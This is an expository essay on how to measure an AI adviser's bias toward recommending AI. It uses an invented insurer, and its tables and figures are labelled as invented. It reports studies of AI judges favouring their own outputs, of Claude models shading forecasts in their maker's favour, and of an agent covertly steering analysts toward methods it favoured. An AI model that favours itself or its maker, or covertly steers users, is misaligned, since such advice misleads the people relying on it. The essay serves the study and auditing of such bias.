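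Each study used a single model as the judge. They make it likely that some newer models favour AI writing more than people do, but they can't establish how common this is. They also don't test advice about whether to use AI, where an adviser judges a system's performance rather than its prose.

### How experts fail as a standard

Experts can be biased against algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's predictions or a human's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make predictions were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes. Compared with a panel of people like this, an adviser that always bet on the better predictor would seem biased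 toward algorithms.

A claims manager who has spent years correcting a computer system's mistakes may react the same way. Hiding which option is AI should help, and it also prevents the preference for work labeled as human that people show when they judge writing. It can't help if the question is general, such as whether AI would handle burst pipes well.

Experts may also have a stake in the answer. A manager may choose staff to keep their department from shrinking, or AI because their bonus depends on cutting costs. Even without a stake, the baseline depends on whom the reviewer asks. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers who had trained as writers with 516 college-educated general readers. When the AI worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers preferred the human-written excerpts for quality by nearly eight to one, while the general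 readers preferred the AI's. The same model could therefore look strongly biased toward AI when compared with the trained readers but unbiased when compared with the general readers. The trained readers may have better judgement, or they may favour the style of their own profession.

Agreement within a group is some evidence that its judgments are reliable. It is often measured by *kappa*, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. For writing quality, kappa was 0.41 among the trained readers and only 0.08 among the general readers, so one general reader's verdict is a very poor guide to another's. Even strong agreement wouldn't prove the trained readers right, because they could share a prejudice.

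Weak agreement can even mean that the adviser knows better than the experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), people with graduate-level training compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Two of them agreed on the better report 58% of the time, while an AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. Suppose each pair has a right answer, each expert finds it with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. Two experts then agree with probability

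*q*² + (1 − *q*)²,

which is 58% when *q* is 70%. A judge that is right with probability *j* agrees with such an expert 0.7*j* + 0.3(1 − *j*) of the time, so the observed 68% would make the judge right 95% of the time. The estimate is very rough, because the study had only ten pairs and the interval around the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. At the lower end, the judge would be right only 60% of the time and so would be worse than the experts.

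The insurer should ask several people because, under the same assumptions, a majority of five experts who are each right 70% of the time is right 84% of the time. Adding more experts won't help if they all make the same mistakes.

### When experts overrate AI

An adviser's pro-AI bias can also go undetected because the experts used for comparison are themselves too favourable to AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported the first of METR's two trials with programmers. The 16 participants had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for each task. At the end, they estimated how AI had affected their speed. The researchers also asked outside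 experts to forecast the effect. The table converts the answers into minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

An adviser that had predicted 85 minutes would have seemed more sceptical of AI than any of these groups, but would still have been 34 minutes too optimistic. Doing the work changed the programmers' estimates by only four minutes, so experience of using AI is no substitute for measuring its effect.

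The trial was small, and it tested experienced programmers on large projects they knew well. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI doesn't help in other settings or that later models wouldn't help in this one. The estimates from METR's second trial favoured AI, but they are unreliable because many programmers avoided working without it. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, so comparing times alone could miss part of the effect.

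A newer pilot avoids this difficulty by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that the newer model helps more on this task, but it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

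People's estimates of AI's benefits have grown. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The two can differ because AI encourages people to do extra tasks that are quick but not very important. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew how wrong programmers' estimates had been in 2025. The current estimates may be more accurate, but an insurer that used them as its standard would need to decide whether its claim was about speed or value.

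### Blind grading of finished work

Experts can also compare finished work instead of predicting who would do it better. OpenAI's GDPval, a test published in 2025, does this for 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their real work and produced the documents themselves. Other experts in the same occupation then judged whether a model's work was better than, as good as or worse than the professional's, without being told which was which.

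When the test came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, and newer models will probably score higher. Scores are rising so quickly that even a well-run comparison with humans goes out of date within months.

The insurer would also need the wins alone, not wins and ties combined, because it counts ties in favour of staff. If a model won 40% of comparisons and tied 31%, its combined score would be 71%, but an adviser that recommended AI as the better option would be right only 40% of the time.

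GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the model usually gets one attempt. Much real work, by contrast, involves finding out what a client wants. The graders also judge the finished product and not what happens when someone uses it, so they could prefer a persuasive legal memo whose argument later fails in court.

The blinding may also be imperfect. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, most participants guessed which text a model had revised, though they weren't very sure. They cited clues such as punctuation, bullet lists and uniform sentence length. If graders recognise AI work, their attitude to AI can influence the result even when the work is unlabelled.

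Replacing expert graders with models is cheaper but less reliable. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave medical specialists and leading models the same blind comparisons of AI answers to clinical questions. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated with the specialists' at −0.20. Combining several models raised the correlation only to −0.07.

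### Running the comparison

The insurer can reduce most of these problems when it sets up the panel:

1. Recruit people who know claims handling but gain nothing from the answer, such as managers from a company in another market. Pay them the same whatever they choose.
2. Give the panel and the adviser identical material with the labels hidden. Afterwards, check the blinding by asking the panel to guess which option was AI.
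3. Have at least five people judge each type of claim separately, and report how often they agree as well as the majority's choice.
4. Collect their answers before they see the adviser's.
5. Include some types of claim for which the insurer already knows the right answer.
6. Run a trial on the types where the panel and the adviser disagree.

Experts on the panel shouldn't judge their own work. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) followed this rule with 28 writers who also served as judges, and never told them which texts were AI-generated.

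The fourth step matters because AI advice influences experts more than they realise. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 data analysts make four decisions with an AI agent. For each decision, the agent secretly favoured one of two defensible methods, chosen at random. The analysts chose the favoured method 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A panel that had read the adviser's reasons would probably share its bias, and the comparison would then fail to detect it.

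Known answers can be used to check whether the panel is biased. Suppose the insurer has results for 40 types, and the panel passes over a better AI option for five of them and wrongly picks AI for three. It has then picked AI for two types too few, which scales up to a shortfall of 10 across 200 types, exactly the correction that the managers' count of 110 needs. But with only 40 cases, the margin of error on that estimate is about 28 types either way. Forty known answers are therefore enough to detect a large bias in the panel, but not to correct a small one reliably.

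Trials on the disputed types are more informative. These invented figures combine the adviser's and the managers' choices with the results of the full trial.

| | AI better | Staff as good or better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both picked AI | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| Only the adviser picked AI | 23 | 37 | 60 |
| Only the managers picked AI | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Both picked staff | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

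The adviser and the managers disagree on 70 types. The managers are right about 41 of these and the adviser about 29. If the insurer always sided with its managers, it would be wrong about those 29, including 23 for which only the adviser recognised that AI was better.

Testing only the disputed types would cut the trial by almost two thirds, but it would miss mistakes that the adviser and managers share. If the insurer assumed they were right whenever they agreed, it would conclude that AI was better for 127 types and put the adviser's excess at 33 instead of 40. The insurer should therefore also test a random sample of the 130 types on which they agree, especially the 100 for which both picked AI.

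## When outcomes are missing or only partly known

The insurer's trial gave results for both AI and staff on every type of claim. Most organisations have results only for the option they chose, and some have none.

### When only the chosen option has a result

Suppose the insurer skips the trial and lets its adviser send each of 2,000 storm-damage claims to AI or to staff. Auditors then count how many claims were settled wrongly. The figures in this example are invented.

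| | Wrongly settled by AI | Wrongly settled by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Easy claims | 18 of 900 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Hard claims | 15 of 100 (15%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| All claims | 33 of 1,000 (3.3%) | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) |

Staff did better than AI on both easy and hard claims. AI looks almost three times as accurate in the bottom row only because the adviser sent it mostly easy claims. If staff had handled all 2,000 claims at the same error rates, they would have made 110 errors instead of the 124 that staff and AI made together. The insurer could discover this only if it recorded how hard each claim was. The adviser may have judged difficulty from something no database contains, such as a confused covering letter.

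Researchers who study discrimination often have incomplete records like these. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer sees the performance only of the people it hires. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) describes this limitation. The economist Gary Becker proposed the *outcome test* for such cases. It compares how often favourable decisions succeed in each group, rather than how often each group receives them. If a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank probably required minority applicants to be more reliable than white applicants to get a loan.

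The same test works for an adviser that approves or rejects proposed projects. If the adviser sets a lower bar for AI projects, the AI projects it approves should succeed less often than the other projects it approves.

But average success rates can differ even when the bar is the same. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example in which police search every driver who is at least 10% likely to be carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying it, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches then succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for black drivers, so the officers seem to search black drivers on weaker suspicion, although they apply the same 10% bar to everyone. The averages mislead because they include drivers far above the bar, and only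 the success rate for drivers close to the bar shows where it is.

It helps to compare approval rates as well as success rates. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, prove that one group faced a higher bar if it was approved less often and its approved members succeeded more often. The proof assumes, roughly, that the decision maker finds it about equally hard to tell good candidates from bad ones in each group. Gaebler and Goel found that this assumption held approximately in data from lending, education and criminal justice.

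It may not hold for AI projects. An adviser might know so little about new AI products that it gives every AI project the same chance of success, but still be able to tell good conventional projects from bad ones.

| | AI projects | Conventional projects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, as far as the adviser can tell | 60% for all | 90% for half, 30% for the rest |
| Approved, with a bar of 50% for both | 100% | 50% |
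| Success rate of approved projects | 60% | 90% |

The adviser applies the same standard to every project, but approves AI projects twice as often, and those projects succeed less often, so both comparisons wrongly suggest a bias toward AI. The opposite error is also possible. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two situations with identical search rates and success rates, in which the police were biased against one group in the first and against the other group in the second.

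### Looking near the cutoff

The insurer can avoid the problem with averages by examining claims the adviser found hard to decide. Suppose the adviser scores each claim from 0 to 100 on how suitable it is for AI, and the insurer sends those scoring 50 or more to AI. Claims that score 49 and claims that score 51 are nearly alike, so any difference in their error rates should come mainly from who handled them. This method is called regression discontinuity. CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a report from a workshop of computer scientists, economists and lawyers, recommends it for measuring the effects of algorithms when an experiment isn't possible.

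If the adviser's only aim is to minimise errors, AI and staff should have about the same error rate near the cutoff. If AI gets 12% of claims just above the cutoff wrong and staff get 8% of those just below it wrong, the adviser is sending too many claims to AI. With 500 claims on each side, the margin of error on that 4-point difference is about 3.7 points, so the insurer needs many claims near the cutoff. The insurer also learns nothing from this comparison about claims far from the cutoff.

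Random assignment covers those as well. The insurer could let the adviser decide 95% of claims and assign the other 5% to AI or staff at random. These random assignments would show how AI performs on claims the adviser would have kept for staff, and how staff perform on claims it would have given to AI. Similar variation sometimes occurs without an experiment. If managers receive claims in rotation and some use AI more readily than others, some claims will go to AI while similar ones go to staff. Gaebler and Goel describe a study that used such variation to estimate outcomes for people at the margin.

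### Using other models as the standard

An insurer with no outcome data needs a substitute. Human experts' judgments are one option, though experts make errors too. A cheaper option is *proxy truth*, which usually means the majority verdict of other models.

*Beyond the Surface* measured how far models favour their own answers, using a panel's judgments as a proxy for the truth. A model compared its answers with a rival's, and a panel of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) judged the same pairs. The model's self-preference was the rate at which it chose its own answers minus the rate at which the panel chose them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time. The panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen underrated its answers, even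 though it chose them more often than Llama did.

The same subtraction is less reliable for advice about AI. As with the claims managers, the gap between the adviser and the panel equals the adviser's real excess only if the panel has no excess of its own. *Beyond the Surface* assumes that the panel members' biases are small or cancel out. That is plausible when they judge answers that none of them wrote, but less plausible when they choose between AI and people, because every panel member is an AI.

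The paper also compared the panel with human judges on 100 pairs of answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. The panel preferred the larger model's answer in 66% of pairs and people did in 63%, but they chose the same answer in only 74% of pairs. Judges with those two rates would agree about 54% of the time by chance. The totals were close because the disagreements went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Models wrote both answers, so this check couldn't reveal a shared preference for AI answers over human ones.

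Mistakes in proxy truth can also affect attempts to correct a bias. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used a majority vote of three models to identify cases in which a Llama model wrongly preferred its own summaries, then altered the model's internal activity to change those choices. Three of the four versions of this alteration reversed 97% of the choices that the vote labelled wrong, but they also reversed between 47% and 93% of the model's choices of its own summary that the vote labelled right. Where the vote mislabelled a correct choice as wrong, reversing that choice would have made the model's judgement worse.

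### Separating ability from bias without outcomes

Yang and colleagues studied self-preference in 20 models. They tested for bias with pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, and for ability with pairs of unequal quality. To sort the pairs, they used scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a proxy for true quality. Both models scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points.

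A model's ability to recognise the better answer was a poor guide to its fairness. LongCat-Flash-Chat recognised the better answer 87% of the time and DeepSeek-V3-0324 82%, but only LongCat strongly favoured its own answers. Of the 13 models that passed the ability test, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others and three did neither.

Both measures depend on the two scoring models. The models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the largest difference at which two answers counted as equally good. Three human experts agreed with the models about whether two answers were equally good in 79.8% of difficult pairs.

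Averaging the two scoring models' scores reduces random differences but not a bias that both models share. Suppose both overrate AI work by one point. An AI-written report and a human-written one that each score 8 would then count as equal, although the human one is better. An adviser that chose each half the time would appear unbiased. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are relative to the scoring models, not to an absolute standard.

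### Identical votes, opposite truths

Checking whether models agree can't reveal an error that they all make. In this invented example, an adviser and a panel of three other models vote on five types of claim in two possible worlds. The votes are the same in both worlds, but the better option for each type of claim is reversed from one world to the other.

| Claim type | Adviser | Panel | Better option in world 1 | Better option in world 2 |
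|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreens | AI | AI, 3 to 0 | AI | Staff |
| Stolen bicycles | AI | AI, 3 to 0 | AI | Staff |
| Burst pipes | AI | AI, 2 to 1 | AI | Staff |
| Storm damage | AI | AI, 3 to 0 | AI | Staff |
| House fires | Staff | Staff, 3 to 0 | Staff | AI |

The adviser recommends AI for four types. In world 1 it is right every time, so its excess is zero. In world 2 AI is better for only one type, so the excess is 60 points. The excess measured against the panel's majority is zero in both worlds.

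World 2 is an extreme case because the adviser gets everything wrong, but a smaller mistake shared by the adviser and the panel would also go unnoticed. If both were wrong only about windscreens and stolen bicycles, the real excess would be 40 points, but the measured excess would still be zero. A reviewer could reasonably assume that models usually do better than chance on many subjects, but the votes are not evidence for that, so the evidence has to come from outcomes somewhere.

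*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes the same asymmetry. If two experts disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but complete agreement doesn't show how accurate they are. This makes disagreement useful even without outcomes. The insurer's adviser and its claims managers disagreed on 70 of the 200 types, so they made at least 70 mistakes between them. At least one side therefore made 35 or more, though the disagreements don't show which side.

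### How often models share their mistakes

Models often make the same mistakes, which makes panels of them less convincing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies.

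*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one.

A choice between AI and staff has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. What matters there is whether they go wrong on the same cases. If *n* judges have an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, they provide about as much information as

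*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. Adding any number of similar judges could never raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because the standard was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves.

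The problem persists in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding different kinds of model can help, since leading models and small open-weight ones had few errors in common. A mixed panel of 11 was worth 3.8 independent judges, although its majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%).

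None of these studies tested advice about AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) comes closer. It examined forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the models also all expected too much of technology, overestimating the chance of "yes" on technology questions by an average of 25 points. Human forecasters had made errors of almost the same size before ChatGPT appeared, so Spiro suggests that the models learned them from human writing. The study had only about two dozen technology questions and the models are old, so this is weak evidence of a shared tendency.

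The salary experiment by Trabelsi and colleagues shows how a shared bias would distort a proxy for the truth. If a reviewer used the eleven models' average gap of 7.5 percentage points as the standard, Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a gap of 4.6 points, would seem to underrate AI by about three points, even though it overrated AI relative to the recorded wages, as the other models did.

A low correlation wouldn't rule out a shared bias either. Correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together around their averages, not how large those averages are. If every model overestimated AI salaries by 7 points plus some independent random error, the correlation would be zero. Averaging over a larger panel would cancel the random errors, but the estimate would converge on a value 7 points too high.

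### What consistency checks add

A reviewer without outcomes can still test whether the adviser contradicts itself, for example by reversing the question. The insurer asks for the probability *f* that AI will make fewer errors than staff and, in a separate session, the probability *g* that staff will make no more errors than AI. Exactly one of these claims must be true, so *f* and *g* should add up to 100%.

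Suppose the adviser answers 70% and 50%. The total is 120%, so at least one answer is 10 points or more too high. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) treats such answers as prices and measures the contradiction by the profit that a trader could make from them whatever happened. The same calculation gives the single probability *p* that best reconciles them:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = √[ *f*/(1 − *f*) × (1 − *g*)/*g* ].

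Here *p* is about 60%. Reversing the question matters because models may lean toward "yes" whatever the subject. All three models in Spiro's study overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average. If the insurer asked only whether AI would do better, it could mistake this tendency for pro-AI bias.

The insurer can also check whether the adviser demands the same evidence for AI as for people. It might ask whether to adopt a new AI system that settled 45 of 50 claims correctly in a trial, then ask the same about a new team of people with the same results. If the adviser approves the system but wants a longer trial for the team, it should be able to justify the difference. It might reasonably say that software treats identical claims identically, while a team's performance varies with who is working. But software can also change with its next update, and an adviser that mentions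 only the points in AI's favour is applying a double standard.

The insurer can run a similar test with failures. It tells the adviser that an AI system overpaid a burst-pipe claim by £2,000 because it misread an invoice, and asks what to do. In another session, the insurer says an employee made the same mistake. An adviser that favours AI might treat the system's mistake as a bug that the supplier will fix, but the employee's as proof that people are unreliable. The insurer should also check for the opposite bias, since people in earlier betting experiments forgave a person's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's.

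A single contradiction may be random, so the insurer should repeat each check across many types of claim and see whether the contradictions usually favour AI. If they do, the insurer has evidence of unequal treatment. It still doesn't know which answer to correct, because the adviser may be too generous to AI, too harsh on people, or both.

An adviser can pass every check and still be inaccurate. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of doing better than staff. Estimates of 80% for AI and 20% for staff are consistent but 30 points off. Estimates of 55% and 50% are closer to the truth, even though they add up to more than 100%. Corrada-Emmanuel argues that consistency is all a reviewer can establish without ground truth. A consistent adviser could still recommend AI for every type of claim in world 2.

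### Setting bounds on the excess

The insurer can also calculate the range of possible values for the excess. Its adviser recommends AI for 80% of claim types. If AI is better for a share *t*, the excess is 80% − *t*. Without any results, *t* could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the excess lies between −20 and +80 points. At −20 the adviser recommends AI too rarely, while at +80 AI is never better and every recommendation of it is wrong. Agreement among models doesn't narrow this range unless the insurer assumes something about their accuracy.

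Even a small trial helps a great deal. Suppose the insurer picks 50 types at random and finds AI better for 30 of them, or 60%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 13.6 points.

AI is therefore probably better for between 46% and 74% of all types, so the excess is between about 6 and 34 points. The insurer now has good evidence that the adviser leans too far toward AI, but doesn't know by how much. The formula treats the 50 types as a sample from a very large number, but the insurer has only 200, so the correct interval is slightly narrower, at about 8 to 32 points.

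This result depends on the types having been chosen at random. If the insurer had tested the 50 types that were easiest to audit, the results would be little evidence about the other 150. AI could be better for none or all of those, so its share of the full 200 could be anywhere from 15% to 90%. The excess would lie between −10 and +65 points, which is not much better than having no trial.

The interval also depends on the AI system, the staff and the mix of claims staying as they were during the trial, and on the trial having correctly identified the better option for each of the 50 types. If it was wrong about one type in ten, regardless of which option was better, AI's true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. The excess would then be between roughly 0 and 35 points, so the insurer could no longer be confident that the adviser favours AI too much. Auditing more claims of each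 type would reduce these mistakes, while adding more types to the trial would reduce only sampling error.

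## What to conclude and do while the question is open

A review of AI advice can conclude that the adviser favors AI, that this preference exceeds a benchmark, or that self-interest affects the advice. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and the phrase "pro-AI bias" can obscure the differences. Trabelsi and colleagues, for example, define it as systematically elevating AI above other plausible options. That definition would include an adviser that ranks AI first because AI is best.

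The table gives wording the insurer could use. The fee test in the last row is invented, like the insurer's other results.

| Verdict | Evidence required | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | A count of recommendations | "The adviser recommended AI for 160 of 200 types of claim (80%)." |
| Excess | Independent results for the same cases | "In a year-long trial, AI made fewer errors for 120 types (60%). The adviser's lean exceeds this by 20 percentage points." |
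| Self-interest | A test that changes only who gains | "Not determined. The adviser wrongly picked AI for 48 types when its maker's fee depended on the choice and for 46 when it did not. The margin of error is about seven types either way." |

The wording should name the benchmark, because the adviser's excess was 50 types over the claims managers but 40 over the trial results. It should also avoid claims about what the adviser intended. *Loyalty Capture* cautions that even a clear response to incentives doesn't establish that a model recognised a conflict of interest and suppressed it.

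Nor does a verdict about the adviser apply to every answer it gives. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years, while mentioning a company the user might invest in. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic, their maker. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. To estimate how many answers the company's name had changed, the researchers compared the share of favourable answers with the model's own company (*f*<sub>1</sub>) and with others (*f*<sub>0</sub>):

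share of biased answers = (*f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − *f*<sub>0</sub>).

If the share of favourable answers rose from 50% to 70%, then out of every 100 answers, 40 would be biased and another 30 would have been favourable anyway. The insurer couldn't tell from the figures which were which, so it could report that a stake affects its adviser's recommendations, but not that the stake affected the one about burst pipes.

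### When "not determined" is the right verdict

A test that finds no bias may have been too weak to detect it. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) worded such a result carefully in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*. In their study, 354 French doctors rated their confidence in a drug trial's conclusions from 0 to 10. Doctors who saw the trial's funding source and its researchers' conflicts of interest gave ratings 0.4 points lower than doctors who saw neither, with a confidence interval from 1.3 lower to 0.4 higher. Because the study was only large enough to detect a large effect, Buffel du Vaure and colleagues reported "no evidence of a large impact" rather than no impact.

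Suppose a test detects 40% of biased advisers and wrongly flags 5% of unbiased ones. If the insurer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an adviser is biased, a pass lowers that probability only to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.95), or 39%. Betley and colleagues point out that a model may show no bias either because it keeps its preferences out of its answers or because it has no preference between the outcomes in that test. A model that passes for the second reason could still be biased on another question.

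The reverse mistake is to treat an adviser as biased because nobody has shown it to be accurate. If a small trial puts the excess between 0 and 35 points, the adviser may be accurate or badly biased, and the review should report that range.

Reviewers may find it harder to say that the evidence is insufficient if they consult AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had a financial incentive to be accurate. A reviewer should therefore decide whether the evidence is sufficient before asking an AI system to interpret it.

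### How much a recommendation is worth

In the trial, the adviser was right for 114 of the 160 claim types where it recommended AI (71%) and for 34 of the 40 where it recommended staff (85%). If it performs the same way on new types of claim that the insurer hasn't tested, its advice will be more reliable when it recommends staff, against its lean toward AI.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how much a recommendation should change the insurer's opinion. It divides the probability that the adviser recommends AI when AI is better by the probability that it recommends AI when AI isn't. In the trial these were 114/120 and 46/80, so the ratio is

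0.95/0.575 ≈ 1.65.

Before any advice, the odds that AI is better are 120 to 80, or 1.5. A recommendation of AI multiplies these odds by 1.65, to about 2.48, which raises the probability that AI is better from 60% to 71%. For a recommendation of staff, the likelihood ratio is 0.425/0.05, or 8.5, which raises the probability that staff are as good or better from 40% to 85%.

The adviser helps this insurer only when it recommends staff. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the insurer would use AI for everything without advice, and would be wrong about 80 of every 200 types. The adviser recommends staff for 40 of the 200, correctly for 34 and wrongly for 6, which reduces the mistakes to 52.

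An adviser that always recommends AI has a likelihood ratio of 1/1, so its advice adds no information. It would be right 60% of the time here, and 95% of the time if AI were better for 190 types, but the insurer could do equally well by always choosing AI without asking. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (2013) states the same result for political pundits whose statements are equally likely whatever the facts.

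Political scientists have noticed that biased advisers can still be useful. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies a 1985 model by Randall Calvert to foreign policy. If an adviser who usually favours a policy recommends against it, that is a warning a neutral adviser could not give.

Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, worked out the effect for newspaper endorsements. In their model, a newspaper endorses the Democrat if its evidence of the candidate's relative quality exceeds a threshold *p*, which is lower for left-leaning papers. The amount by which a Democratic endorsement should raise a reader's opinion of the candidate is proportional to

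*φ*(*p*)/(1 − *Φ*(*p*)),

where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at *p* and *Φ* is the area to its left. This is 0.29 for a left-leaning paper with *p* = −1, 0.80 for a neutral one with *p* = 0, and 1.53 for a right-leaning one with *p* = 1. The surprising endorsement is worth about five times as much as the predictable one.

Surveys of 32,014 people around the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections fitted this pattern. According to Brown University (2011), the *New York Times*'s endorsement of Al Gore persuaded less than 1% of its readers to switch, while surprising endorsements by the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *Denver Post* had the largest effects. But newspaper readers often know their paper's politics, whereas someone consulting a new AI adviser may not know which way it leans, or how far.

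The next table shows how much this matters, assuming that AI is better for 60% of types and that the adviser recommends AI for 95% of those.

| How often the adviser picks AI when staff are as good or better | Chance that a recommendation of AI is right | Chance that a recommendation of staff is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | 91% |
| 57.5% | 71% | 85% |
| 95% | 60% | 40% |

In the bottom row, the adviser recommends staff for 5% of types regardless of which option is better, so those recommendations are no evidence that staff are better. Advice that goes against an adviser's lean deserves extra weight only if the adviser responds to the facts at least some of the time.

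Numerical estimates from a biased adviser may also deserve less trust than rough comparisons. In the economic theory of "cheap talk", an adviser with a known stake can convey only broad ranges, and fewer of them the further its interests diverge from the listener's. Suppose a value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the adviser wants the listener to act as if it were 10 points higher than it is. At best, the adviser can credibly convey whether the value is above or below 30. If it wants the listener to act as if the value were 25 or more points higher, it can credibly convey nothing.

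The theory assumes a calculating adviser whose stake the listener knows, so it applies only loosely to an AI system with mistaken beliefs. Hasani Balyani (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, used it to test eight language models. Telling the models to maximise their payoff rather than be honest made almost no difference to their messages, which suggests that telling a model to be honest is a weak safeguard.

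### Deciding without knowing the bias

The insurer doesn't always need to know the exact excess. It can subtract the largest and smallest plausible values and see whether its choice changes. For storm damage, the adviser exaggerated AI's advantage by between 1 and 4 errors per 100 claims. The insurer needs AI to prevent at least one error per 100 to justify the expense. If the same range applies to three new types of claim, the results are:

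| Claim type | Advantage the adviser claims | Advantage after correction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost luggage | 8 points | 4 to 7 points | AI |
| Hail damage | 3 points | −1 to 2 points | Unclear |
| Broken phones | 1.5 points | −2.5 to 0.5 points | Staff |

Only hail damage needs further investigation. The insurer should still check the correction on a few of the new types, because an adviser may exaggerate more about some claims than others.

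When the adviser gives only a recommendation, the insurer can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *C* be the cost of wrongly adopting AI, *B* the cost of wrongly refusing it, and *p* the probability that AI is better. Adopting AI has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Suppose wrongly adopting AI for one type of claim costs an insurer £30,000, including £20,000 to rehire and retrain staff, and wrongly refusing it costs £15,000. Adopting AI then has the lower expected cost if the probability that adopting is right is above 67%. At 71%, adopting has an expected cost of about £8,600 and refusing about £10,700, so the insurer should adopt. But if the adviser's bias is unknown and the probability could be anywhere from 60% to 88%, the right choice is unclear.

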